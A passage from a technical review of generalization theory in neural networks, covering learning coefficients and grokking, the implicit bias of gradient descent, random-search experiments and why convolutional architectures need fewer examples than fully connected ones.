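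Cullen and colleagues remark that the coefficient can be lower after training. If the trained solution uses only h′ distinct units, they replace h with h′, which gives 79h′. This is below 27,136 if h′ is at most 343, about a third of the units. The paper does not report how many distinct units its trained networks use, so this condition is untested. Unused units also add to the coefficient. If a unit's weights are all zero, the loss rises more slowly than quadratically when they change, so by the Hessian-rank bound 79h′ is only a lower limit. The remark excludes such cases by requiring the solution to be locally smooth.

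The generic value is also too high for this task. The loss depends on the network only through its 53 outputs on each of 2,809 possible inputs, or 148,877 numbers in total. The generic formula applies to smooth solutions, where the coefficient is half the number of independent ways the outputs can change, so it can't exceed about 74,400. For the paper's default training set, which contains 40% of the pairs, the limit is about 29,800.

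Freezing the first layer is a separate problem that the appendices don't resolve. The proof takes second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output weights alone and never adds the first layer back, so one formula describes a model with trainable first-layer weights and the other a model without them. Restoring the first layer can only raise the Hessian's rank, so 27,136 is a lower limit for the full network at an exact fit. This supports the paper's ordering, because the memorizing solution is, if anything, more complex than the paper's formula suggests.

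A more basic difficulty is that a memorizing solution is not a minimum of the population loss, so λ/n does not describe its test error. Cullen and colleagues state that they study the loss on a fixed dataset. Both solutions have nearly zero loss there, and the one with the lower coefficient gets more posterior probability if the remaining terms of the free energy are similar. With more data, the memorizing solution would no longer fit, and its loss would raise its free energy enough to rule it out, so a high coefficient is not the reason it predicts badly.

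### The estimated coefficient during grokking

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the network with 100 random seeds and estimated the coefficient throughout training, using only training data. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply. The same pattern appeared for other values of p, widths, step sizes and strengths of weight decay. The estimate can therefore track generalization without held-out data, but the researchers do not claim to derive the timing of the transition from the theory.

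They also tracked an estimate of the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace peaked and fell alongside the coefficient until the end of the transition. Afterwards the trace rose again while the coefficient kept falling to a plateau. They interpret this to mean that training simplified the network while sharpening the directions still in use.

The way the sampler works offers a simpler explanation for much of this agreement. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic with curvatures aᵢ, an ideal sampler with inverse temperature β and a pull of strength γ toward the trained weights gives the estimate

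½ Σᵢ nβaᵢ/(nβaᵢ + γ).

This estimate has the same form as the sum of the learnabilities, with γ/(nβ) as the threshold. The experiments used nβ = 30 and γ = 5, so the estimate mainly counts directions with curvature above about 0.17. When most curvatures are smaller than that, the estimate is about three times the Hessian's trace, so the curves for the two quantities must rise and fall together.

The absolute values of the estimates can't be compared with the formulas. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 27,136 would require the sampled networks to have an average loss about 900 higher than the trained network's. If the loss is half the squared error, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only 0.5 per example. When Cullen and colleagues varied the sampler's step size and pull on a single trained model, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude, so they kept the sampler settings fixed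 and tested only trends.

### Wider networks with higher coefficients

For a fixed p, the final estimate rises in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width eventually generalize. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network does not simply contain the narrow network's solution plus redundant units.

The rise alone doesn't establish that, because the coefficient can grow with width even when every unit is redundant. This happens in Watanabe's network with one input, one output and a zero target, where the exact coefficient is 5 for 100 hidden units and 50 for 10,000. The proportional rise in the quadratic networks could also come partly from the sampler, which has more directions to count in a wider network.

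The paper takes the rise with width as support for the generic formula ½h(3p − 1), but this is hard to reconcile with its account of grokking, because the formula gives the generalizing solution a higher learning coefficient than the memorizing one. The interpretation and the account of grokking can both hold only if the number of distinct units grows in proportion to width while staying below about a third of it.

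The finding means that when two networks differ in width, the one with the lower coefficient is not necessarily better. In experiments by Geiger, Spigler and colleagues on other tasks, test error fell as width increased, whereas if λ/n described these networks, the wider ones would need more data to reach the same error. It is safer to compare coefficients between stages of one training run, or between solutions of the same network under the same sampler settings.

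### Murfet's comparison and the interpolating information criterion

On AXRP, Murfet said he was not an expert on tangent kernels. He thought the study of very wide networks at initialization was probably the main success of deep learning theory, because practitioners can use it to set step sizes and other training settings as networks grow. He doubted that kernel results describe training beyond its early phase. Researchers can add corrections for finite width, but he judged that work less rigorous than singular learning theory and more qualitative than quantitative.

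The kernel formula lacks a complete proof, so his point about rigor is fair. But the formula predicts a wide network's test error at finite n, which makes his criticism that it is qualitative harder to accept.

Filan asked how singular learning theory would account for the size of the initial weights, which determines whether a network trains lazily or learns features. Murfet said he had not thought about it, but speculated that the effect would enter through the constant term of the free energy, which includes the prior probability of each region of parameter space. In a small model that he and his collaborators had studied, this term was not negligible at the sample sizes they used. The term also matters in the linearized example, where it cancels nearly all of λ log n. Singular learning theory can't predict the effect of initialization without calculating this term.

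Murfet also expected the two theories to meet eventually, and pointed to work by his colleague Liam Hodgkinson. In *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023), Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues look for a counterpart of the Bayesian information criterion that doesn't require n to be large. They study regression models with more parameters than training outputs, where the weights that fit the data exactly form a surface. They replace the prior over weights with the distribution it implies over the model's outputs on the training inputs. The new model has as many unknowns as data points and gives the training data the same probability density as the original model. As the assumed noise goes to zero, that density approaches the implied prior's density at the observed labels.

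A linear model with a normal prior shows what the criterion measures. Let X be the matrix of n training inputs, one per row, and let ŵ be the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly. If we choose the prior's variance to suit the data, twice the negative log-probability per label is, up to a constant,

log |ŵ|² + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n.

Lower values of the criterion are better. In the linear case, multiplying every feature by the same constant leaves the criterion unchanged, just as rescaling a kernel leaves its learnabilities unchanged when there is no ridge. For a nonlinear network, XXᵀ becomes the matrix of tangent-kernel values between training points at the trained weights. The first term becomes the logarithm of the drop in log prior density from its peak to the solution, and the criterion gains a term for the curvature of the surface.

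The criterion needs no held-out labels, whereas the spectral formula needs the target's coefficients. But it ranks models by how probable they made the training labels and does not give a test error. Its derivation requires the network's outputs on the training inputs to vary independently at every exact fit, which excludes the singular points where the coefficient of a linearized network falls below the true one. The derivation also excludes the log loss used for classification, because that loss never reaches zero, though Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest using a squared-error score instead.

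The result depends heavily on the prior, which determines how likely each exact fit is. Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that in practice the optimizer often sets this prior implicitly.

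## Implicit bias: which solutions gradient methods prefer

The solution a training run reaches depends on its starting point and update rule as well as the data. The λ/n law includes neither the starting point nor the update rule, and kernel theory covers only the case where the features stay fixed.

### Regression and classification with linear models

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear model, which predicts w·x, to minimize squared error. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if w starts at zero, it remains a linear combination of them. If training reaches an exact fit w, any other exact fit is w + v, where v is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w. The squared length of w + v is |w|² + |v|², so gradient descent has found the exact fit with the smallest norm. From another starting point w₀, it finds the exact fit closest to w₀.

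In the running example with n = 100, gradient descent started from zero leaves the matrix at zero in the 924 input directions that the data don't cover. If the entries start as random draws with variance 1/1,024, no amount of training changes the matrix in those directions, and the leftover randomness adds about 462/σ² to the generalization error.

The solution also depends on the update rule. Suppose a linear model has one training example, with input (3, 1) and label 10. Gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (3, 1). The Adam optimizer divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so from zero it moves both weights equally and reaches (2.5, 2.5). Both solutions fit the example exactly, but for the new input (1, −1) the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 0.

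Classification differs because the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) for labels y = ±1, never reaches zero. If some w classifies every training example correctly, scaling w up always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

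This happens because each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−y w·x) once its prediction is confident. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary exponentially dominate the rest. The direction of w then becomes a positive combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin separator. *GD's Implicit Bias on Separable Data*, a forum walk-through of the result, stresses that minimizing the loss doesn't by itself explain this outcome, since many other directions also drive the loss to zero.

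Gradient flow can converge slowly to the maximum-margin direction, even with only two training examples. Suppose one example has label +1 and lies at (1, 2), the other has label −1 and lies at (−1, 1), and the loss is the sum of e^(−y w·x) over both. The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical axis, so the maximum-margin w points along the first coordinate. Starting from zero, the second weight converges to (log 2)/3, about 0.23, while the first grows like log(1.89t), where t is training time. The direction of w is 1.8 degrees from the maximum-margin direction at t = 1,000 and 0.9 degrees from it at t = 1,000,000. Unlike in regression, the starting weights don't affect the limiting direction.

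### From linear models to networks

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms is homogeneous. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss, its normalized margin, which is the smallest value of y f(x; w) over the training examples divided by |w|^L, essentially stops falling. Any direction the weights settle into satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing |w|² subject to y f(x; w) ≥ 1 on every training example.

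The proof follows the linear argument, with the gradient of the output replacing the input x. Its conclusion is weaker because the problem is no longer convex, so a point that satisfies the first-order conditions need not have the largest margin. The theorem also describes only the late phase of training, which can last a very long time, as the two-example calculation shows.

Even so, the result suggests that if training favors small weights, its implicit bias is toward functions that the architecture can express with small weights. Two networks that can represent exactly the same functions may then be biased toward different ones.

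### Convolution and sparsity in frequency

Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues showed in 2018 that this happens in linear networks. They compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones whose filters are as long as the input and wrap around its ends. Networks of both kinds compute a linear function β·x and can represent any β.

In a fully connected linear network with L layers and one output, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is L|β|^(2/L). This increases with |β|, so preferring small weights is the same as preferring a β with a small norm. Gradient descent still finds the ordinary maximum-margin separator, whatever the depth.

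A convolutional network has a different cost. The Fourier transform, which writes a list of numbers as a sum of waves, turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency. The strength of β at a frequency k, written β̂ₖ, is therefore a product of L numbers, one from each layer. The cheapest way to produce it gives every layer the same magnitude |β̂ₖ|^(1/L), so the total cost is proportional to

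Σₖ |β̂ₖ|^(2/L).

For two layers, this is the sum of the absolute strengths, which favors functions that use few frequencies. The preference is stronger in deeper networks. The proof assumes, among other things, that the weights settle into a fixed direction.

Suppose two candidate functions of 1,024 inputs both have |β| = 1. One adds all the inputs with equal weight and uses a single frequency, while the other depends only on the first input and uses all 1,024 frequencies equally. In a fully connected network, the implicit penalty is the same for both. In a two-layer convolutional network, the penalty is 32 times as large for the function that depends on one input, and with four layers it is about 181 times as large. This preference for fewer frequencies helps if the true function uses few of them and hurts if it depends on one location. The derivation requires full-length filters, because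 a short filter can't set every frequency independently.

The learning coefficient λ doesn't reflect gradient descent's preference for few frequencies. In regression with the two-layer convolutional network and standard normal inputs, each frequency contributes the same amount to λ whether or not the target uses it, as the product w₁w₂ did in the two-parameter example, so λ = 512 for every target. Only the multiplicity m differs. It is 1 for the function that depends on one position and 513 for the function that sums all positions. At n = 100,000, the next term of the Bayesian formula lowers the predicted error for the sum by about 9%. A Bayesian learner with this network therefore also prefers few frequencies, but this preference doesn't affect the leading term of its error.

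### A target of rank 2

A small matrix problem shows what each account predicts when data are scarce and when they are plentiful. A linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs computes y = BAx, where A and B are 10 × 10 weight matrices. The inputs are standard normal, the noise has variance 1, and the true map W₀ has rank 2, so it depends on only two directions of the input. For this network with h hidden units and a true map of rank r, the formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe derived in 2005 gives

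λ = [40(h + r) − (h + r)²]/8

when h + r is even and at most 20. With h = 10 and r = 2, λ is 42.

The value is the sum of two parts. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 has 36 free parameters, half of which gives the first part, 18. The other 24 comes from the eight unused hidden directions, whose combined effect must be zero in the remaining 8 × 8 block. The least restrictive way to achieve this is for the inputs to affect only four of the unused directions and the outputs to depend only on the other four. This imposes 48 independent conditions on the weights, half of which is 24.

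A learner that fits the 100 matrix entries directly has λ = 50, and one restricted to the true rank has λ = 18. The Bayesian network's λ falls in between. The low rank brings it below 50 even though the rank isn't specified in advance, but the unused units keep it above 18.

Gradient descent on the same network doesn't have this advantage if it is run until it converges. With ten or more examples, only one matrix BA minimizes the training loss, the ordinary least-squares matrix, so the network has no implicit bias at convergence. The error of that matrix is 50/(n − 11) for n above 11, or roughly 50/n, which is worse than the Bayesian average's.

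The bias toward low rank shows up along the way. Write the least-squares matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called modes, each with a strength s known as its singular value. If the weights start small and the two layers start equally strong in each mode, the network's strength z in a mode grows approximately according to

dz/dt = 2z(s − z).

A mode's growth is proportional to its strength z, so each mode rises abruptly after a delay. It reaches half its final strength s at about t = log(s/z₀)/(2s), where z₀ is its starting strength. If the true modes have strengths 2 and 1 and n = 1,000, noise creates further modes with strengths up to about 0.18.

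| Starting strength z₀ | Mode of strength 2 learned at | Mode of strength 1 learned at | Strongest noise mode learned at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 7.9 |

Between the last two times, the network is close to rank 2. Stopping then gives nearly the same estimate as a learner who knew the rank would compute, with an error of about 18/n. Choosing when to stop requires held-out data or some other signal. In their more general model, Ziyin and colleagues also find that smaller initial weights push the switch-on times further apart.

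Murfet told Filan that this staged learning in deep linear networks is what singular learning theory describes for the posterior. The order agrees, since λ rises with the rank of the target, from 37.5 for rank 0 to 40 for rank 1 and 42 for rank 2. But the posterior adds a mode when there are enough examples to justify it, while gradient descent adds it after more training on the same examples, at a time that depends on the initial weights. Murfet also said that researchers don't yet completely understand the local coefficients away from the global minimum, where the network is during these stages.

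With scarce data, knowing the rank may not be enough to recover W₀. Suppose there are five noiseless examples, each giving all ten outputs. The least-norm matrix already has rank 2, because its columns lie in the same plane as those of W₀. If we know the rank, we can conclude that W₀ also maps the five input directions missing from the examples into this plane, which cuts the unknown numbers from 50 to 10. The rank doesn't determine those 10, and the least-norm matrix sets them to zero. Knowing the rank can be enough when the same amount of data is spread over more inputs, with fewer output numbers per example. Suppose each example instead consists of two random vectors x and a, each with ten standard normal entries, and the single number a·(W₀x). The learning coefficients stay the same, but 60 examples no longer determine the 100 entries of W₀ without a bias.

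| Learner | 60 noiseless single-number examples | Many noisy examples: error × n |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fit from zero, or a very wide network with a fixed kernel | on average misses 40% of the squared size of W₀ | 50 |
| Network with ten hidden units, Bayesian average | depends on the prior, and λ/n does not apply | 42 |
| Same network, gradient descent from small weights, run to the end | prefers low rank and may recover W₀ | 50 |
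| Same, stopped after two modes | stopping rule not needed without noise | about 18 |
| Learner that knows the rank | 60 numbers are generally enough for 36 unknowns | 18 |

The 60 examples are enough to identify W₀ in principle, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the low-rank matrix in this type of problem, but not that 60 measurements are enough in a case this small. With plentiful data, the ranking depends on when training stops, whereas the model's learning coefficient does not.

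### How large the initial weights are

In the matrix example, larger initial weights blur the stages together. A still simpler network shows how the final solution changes when several exact fits exist. Let the prediction be β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, with each coefficient built from two weights as β = u² − v², and start all four weights at the same value α. There is one example, with input (2, 1) and label 5. The weights change by multiplication, so gradient flow always keeps

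βₖ = 2α² sinh(c xₖ),

where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2 and the number c grows during training until the fit is exact. For large α, c stays small and sinh is nearly linear, which makes β proportional to x, as in ordinary regression. For small α, c has to become large, and then sinh exaggerates the difference between the two inputs.

| Initial size α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.92 |
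| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.02 |

All four rows fit the example exactly. The first row is the least-norm solution, which a fixed kernel would also give, and training there is lazy. The last row is close to (2.5, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Which of these two predicts better depends on whether the true function uses one input or both.

The learning coefficient of this model is 1 for every target and every α. If Murfet's suggestion is right, α instead affects the constant-order term of the free energy, through the prior.

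The small network can be used to test Murfet's suggestion. Treat the initialization as a normal prior with standard deviation s on each weight. The most probable weights that produce (2.5, 0) have a total squared size of 2.5, against 3 for (2, 1), so the log prior density favors the first solution by 0.25/s². This is a very strong preference for s = 0.1, where the difference is 25, but a weak one for s = 1, where it is 0.25. The difference doesn't depend on n, as the suggestion requires, and gradient descent favors the same solution when the initial weights are small.

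The match fails for large weights. A prior with s = 10 hardly distinguishes between the two solutions and spreads the posterior along the whole line of exact fits. Gradient descent from α = 10 goes to (2, 1) because, in its nearly linear regime, it goes to the nearest exact fit. A prior describes how plausible a setting was before the data arrived, not how far it lies from a particular starting point. So the constant-order term can represent part of the effect of initialization, but not the part due to lazy training.

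### Random search in place of an optimizer

Perhaps the optimizer contributes little, and most weight settings that fit the data generalize. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) proposed an early version of this idea, in which good minima have such large basins that random initialization almost always lands in one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the idea without gradients in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). Their "guess and check" method draws all the weights at random until a draw classifies every training example correctly.

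The networks were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. Each was trained to separate two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images using 2 to 32 examples. Chiang and colleagues reported test accuracy close to that of stochastic gradient descent and much better than that of linear models. They also found that some weight settings of the same network classify the training set perfectly but get all 10,000 test examples wrong, so fitting the training set does not guarantee good test accuracy. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that weight settings that generalize occupy much more of the weight space than those that fit the training set but do not generalize.

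Guess and check samples from a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior and a likelihood of 1 for parameter settings that fit every example and 0 for the rest. The experiment therefore compares gradient descent with the learner that singular learning theory describes, but at sample sizes where the volume of coarse regions matters rather than the exponent λ.

Such samples take a lot of computation to find. A random rule fits 16 binary labels with probability 1 in 65,536, and 32 labels with probability 1 in about 4.3 billion. For larger training sets, the researchers used Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time, and a greedy random search around the best weights found so far. They concede that these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis. Local searches like these may also have an implicit bias, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat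 Minima*, report such a bias for gradient-free methods.

The comparison is open to criticism because Chiang and colleagues compared networks only within groups of similar normalized loss, a measure that removes the effect of scaling up the weights. They state in their slides that gradient descent would do much better without this matching, since random search mostly finds solutions with higher loss. But the margin results predict that gradient descent will reach lower normalized loss, so the matching removes part of the effect that the experiment was meant to test.

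Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the near-tie to initialization. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights give large outputs, so soon after the network fits the data, the loss and its gradients become tiny and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets for each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

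| Method | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random search | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, initial weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard scaled initialization | 96.3% |

The scale of the initial weights makes no difference to random search, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without bias terms does not change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that random search had found, which already fitted the training data. This training improved test accuracy in almost every case.

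Both methods do far better than chance, which is about 50% for two digits. On this task, the architecture and the random draw account for roughly 33 of the 46 percentage points above chance, and gradient descent adds about 13. This split holds only for 16 easy images, but it is hard to reconcile with either extreme claim.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalized better under gradient descent but not under random search, and width did not change the probability that a random network fits the data. They attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer, which found larger margins in wider networks. Adding layers worsened generalization under random search, and under gradient descent generalization stagnated or worsened too, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They limit this conclusion to small training sets and note that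 deeper networks are known to do well with enough data.

They also showed that Chiang and colleagues' evidence for a benefit of width depends on how the loss is normalized. Among random networks with similar normalized loss, accuracy rose with width when they normalized by the size of the weights, but fell when they normalized by how sharply the output changes with the input. Average test accuracy, which needs no normalization, barely changed with width.

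*Neural Redshift* (2024) accepts the random-search result but attributes it mainly to how the architecture turns weights into functions, with the loss having little effect. Its experiments reproduced the result with a squared-error loss, but not when an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions replaced the fully connected network.

### What theory says about random search

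*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorization, the kind of network in the rank-2 example. It proves that the accuracy of random search falls to chance as the network gets wider, while gradient descent from small weights still recovers the low-rank matrix.

One reason is that each entry of BA is a sum over hidden units, so by the central limit theorem the entries in a wide random network behave like independent normal variables, and nothing favors low rank. The low-rank advantage in the learning coefficient also disappears with width. For the rank-2 target, the coefficient is 42 with 10 hidden units, but it reaches 50 at 18 units and stays there. A Bayesian learner with a wide enough network therefore does no better asymptotically than one that fits the matrix directly.

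Depth has the opposite effect in that paper, where random search improves as layers are added. A product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction much more than the others, so it is already close to rank 1. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, however, depth hurt random search. A bias toward low rank helps with a low-rank matrix, but it may not help distinguish two digits.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random search generalizes for ReLU networks of any depth, provided that a small network explains the data. Their learner draws weights uniformly from those that fit the training data to within a tolerance τ. Its error is the probability that a new prediction misses by more than τ. The argument compares two volumes. Let p be the fraction of the weight space in which the network computes nearly the true function. Settings that miss with probability t or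 more survive n independent examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so on average they fill at most that fraction of the space. Once tn is well above log(1/p), the good settings outnumber the bad survivors, and the error is at most about

log(1/p)/n.

When p scales as a tolerance raised to the power λ, log(1/p) is roughly λ times the logarithm of the inverse tolerance, so the bound is a finite-n counterpart of the λ/n law.

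The remaining step is to show that p is not too small. If a network of width w and depth d computes the true function, then a larger network of width W and depth D can compute it with very many different weight settings, since most of its weights can vary freely as long as they don't disturb the small network inside. Earlier work counted these settings for weights restricted to a finite set of values. Madhow and Wang extend the argument to continuous weights, where the copies of the small network must also tolerate small changes in every weight. Ignoring logarithms and the sizes of the input and output, their bound on the error is wdWD/n. This bound grows in proportion to W, whereas the number of parameters grows as W².

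The guarantee is still far from practical sizes. For W = 1,000, D = 10 and a small network with w = 10 and d = 3, with ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the general form of the bound stays above 1 until n exceeds about 7 million. This figure leaves out a further constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The full network has about 9 million parameters. The bound is considerably tighter for some deep small networks that tolerate perturbation well.

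The bound also holds when an adversary has corrupted some labels and the learner must fit the corrupted labels exactly. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound on the error is at best of order Wε, up to logarithms. For a network of width W = 1,000, it guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is corrupted.

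## Architecture as the source of inductive bias

In the random-search experiments, networks sampled without an optimizer classified digits far better than chance, so part of the bias comes from how an architecture maps weights to functions. For images, the usual candidates for its source are the two constraints of a convolutional layer, locality and weight sharing. A locally connected network helps separate their effects because each output depends only on a small patch of the input, as in a convolutional network, but every patch has its own weights.

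### Three architectures on the running example

In the running example, a fully connected linear network has to estimate 1,048,576 matrix entries. A locally connected network with the right windows of nine inputs has 9,216 weights, and a convolutional network with a filter of length nine has nine weights.

With n = 100 examples, the locally connected network solves a separate regression for each output, with nine unknowns and 100 equations. Least squares gives a total error of 4,608/(n − 10). The convolutional network uses all 102,400 output numbers to estimate the same nine weights, so its error is about 4.5/n. The fully connected network's error in the table is the earlier kernel result for the case where the squared filter weights add up to the noise variance.

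| Linear network | Unknown weights | Generalization error at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, gradient descent from zero | 1,048,576 | 517 |
| Locally connected, windows of 9 | 9,216 | 51 |
| Convolutional, filter of 9 | 9 | 0.045 |

Locality reduces the error tenfold here, and weight sharing reduces it by a further factor of more than a thousand. Weight sharing helps so much because all 1,024 outputs supply evidence about the same nine weights.

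For nonlinear networks, counting weights explains much less. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with two, four or six layers and various widths. The convolutional networks had higher test accuracy regardless of the number of parameters. A fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional one can, by setting some weights to zero and repeating others, so its lower accuracy must come from training, which doesn't find those settings.

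### Why a fully connected network can need order d² examples

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves, without analyzing the details of training, that fully connected networks can need more training examples than convolutional ones. The proof uses a symmetry of fully connected networks. From here on, d is the number of inputs.

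If a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix A whose entries start as independent normal draws, then rotating all the training and test inputs does not change the network's accuracy on average over initializations. To show this, we can compare a network trained on the original inputs from starting weights A with one trained on rotated inputs Ux from starting weights AUᵀ, where U is an orthogonal matrix and the later layers start the same. Since AUᵀUx = Ax, the later layers receive the same numbers in both networks. The first-layer gradient of the second network equals that of the first multiplied by Uᵀ, so the first-layer weights still differ only by this factor after every training step, and the two networks have the same accuracy. The starting weights AUᵀ have the same distribution as A, so the average accuracy over initializations is also the same.

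This holds for any depth, width and activation function, and for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, weight decay and any step-size schedule. If someone rotated every photograph in a dataset by the same random U, the pictures would look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network would classify them as accurately as before.

A small example shows how the symmetry limits learning. Each input has one nonzero number, +1 or −1, in one of d positions, and the label is that number's sign. The symmetry implies that the prediction for a new input depends on that input only through its inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, there is at least a 50% chance that the new input's nonzero number is in a position where every training input is zero. The inner products are then all zero whether the number is +1 or −1, so the prediction is no better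 than a guess, and the overall error is at least 1/4.

The main task has d independent standard normal inputs. The label is +1 if the sum of the squares of the first d/2 inputs is larger than that of the rest, and −1 otherwise. A two-layer convolutional network can square every input, add up each half and combine the two sums with trainable weights. If it minimizes the training error, it needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) examples to reach test error ε, however large d is. Gradient descent on the last layer can find such a minimum.

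The lower bound for fully connected networks takes three steps.

1. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of normal inputs. The network therefore has the same average error on the original task as on any task with a rotated labeling rule, so a training procedure that succeeds on one succeeds on all of them.
2. A rotation by 45 degrees turns x₁² − x₂² into a multiple of x₁x₂. The rotated rules therefore include the sign of uᵀQv, where u and v are the two halves of the input and Q is any orthogonal matrix of size d/2. Such matrices have d(d − 2)/8 free dimensions, which is 130,816 for d = 1,024.
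3. The number of clearly different rules in this family grows exponentially with its dimension, while each label supplies at most one bit of information. Identifying the right rule takes on the order of d² examples.

The bound applies below some fixed error level, and the proof does not specify that level or the other constants. A regression version has explicit constants. The target is a sum of squared inputs with unknown coefficients, and the learner has to reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of the target's mean square. For some choice of coefficients, a fully connected network needs at least d(d + 3)(1 − ε)/2 − 1 examples, whereas a convolutional one needs at most d. With d = 1,024 and ε = 1/2, the fully connected network needs at least 262,911 examples and the convolutional one at most 1,024.

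Kernel theory gave a similar limit for a target that depends on one unknown direction, but only for fixed features. The bound of Li and colleagues also covers networks that learn features. These networks still need enough data to choose among a 130,816-dimensional family of rotated rules.

The Adam and AdaGrad optimizers rescale each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. They still treat all input pixels alike, so reordering the pixels in the same way in every image changes nothing. Li and colleagues study this weaker symmetry using images with d pixels in a ring, two of them lit. The network must tell whether the lit pixels are neighbours or have one pixel between them. Suppose both lit pixels in a test image were dark in every training image. Swapping one of them with another pixel that was always dark leaves the training set unchanged but can turn a neighbouring pair into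 a separated one, so the network can't have learned the difference from training. Any learner with this symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to reach an error of 1/4, about 102 for d = 1,024. Nine examples are enough for a convolutional network to make no errors with 99% probability.

Experiments support the direction of the result. When Li and colleagues labeled colour images by whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second, convolutional networks consistently outperformed fully connected ones, both on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. But neither this task nor the main one in the proof resembles object recognition. Their labels compare totals over large fixed parts of the input and involve no local pattern, so these tasks don't show how much locality contributes.

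### Separating locality from weight sharing

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, designed a task closer to finding an object in a picture. The input has k patches of q numbers each, so d = kq. One patch, chosen at random for each example, contains an unknown signal vector of length 1 multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. Every input number also has normal noise with variance σ². The networks have one hidden layer of k units.

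| Network | Examples needed for a fixed error, up to constants and logarithms | For k = 16, q = 64, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least σ²k²q | 16,384 |
| Locally connected | at least σ²kq, at most σ²k(k + q) | 1,024 to 1,280 |
| Convolutional | at most σ²(k + q) | 80 |

(The sketched statement of the lower bound for locally connected networks prints k²q, but the abstract and the proof give kq.)

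The k possible positions of the signal correspond to k perpendicular directions in the input space. Because of its rotation symmetry, a fully connected network has to find each direction among about kq dimensions, which takes on the order of σ²kq examples. An example with the signal in one position carries almost no information about the other directions, so learning all of them takes about k times as many examples. A locally connected network has to search only q dimensions at each position, but it still learns the signal k separate times. Weight sharing lets a convolutional network combine the examples from all positions. Lahoti and colleagues expected the number of examples it needs to grow with q alone, and they attribute the extra k in their bound to their analysis of gradient descent.

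When q is much larger than k, locality and weight sharing each save a factor of about k. In the table's example, each saves a factor of at least 13.

The lower bounds hold for every training method with the right symmetry. The upper bounds apply only to networks whose activation function sets small responses to zero, which suits a weak signal surrounded by noise, and only when training takes two gradient steps. The signal also has to sit exactly in one of k slots, and only one signal can appear at a time, whereas objects in photographs can shift by a single pixel and appear together.

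### The cost of finding a local pattern

A task may need few examples and still take too long to learn. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study labels that depend on q consecutive bits out of d. Their hard case is parity, where the label is the product of those q bits, each +1 or −1, and all inputs are equally likely.

A fully connected network usually starts from weights whose distribution doesn't change when the inputs are reordered. For such a network, the parity of ten neighbouring bits is exactly as hard to learn as the parity of any other ten bits. The initial gradient for an output weight measures how strongly its hidden unit correlates with the target. Because different parities are uncorrelated, one unit's squared correlations with all of them add up to at most a constant, so its average squared correlation with a single parity is tiny.

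For d = 1,024 and q = 10, there are about 3.3 × 10²³ parities. In a network with a million hidden units and an activation function bounded by 1, the expected squared length of the gradient for the output weights is then at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that gradient descent gets stuck at the start unless the network is larger than any polynomial in d. The argument concerns the initial gradient and the precision of computers, as Lahoti and colleagues point out, and it gives no minimum number of examples. A learner that tried every set of ten bits could almost surely identify the right one from 100 noise-free examples, so lack of data isn't the obstacle.

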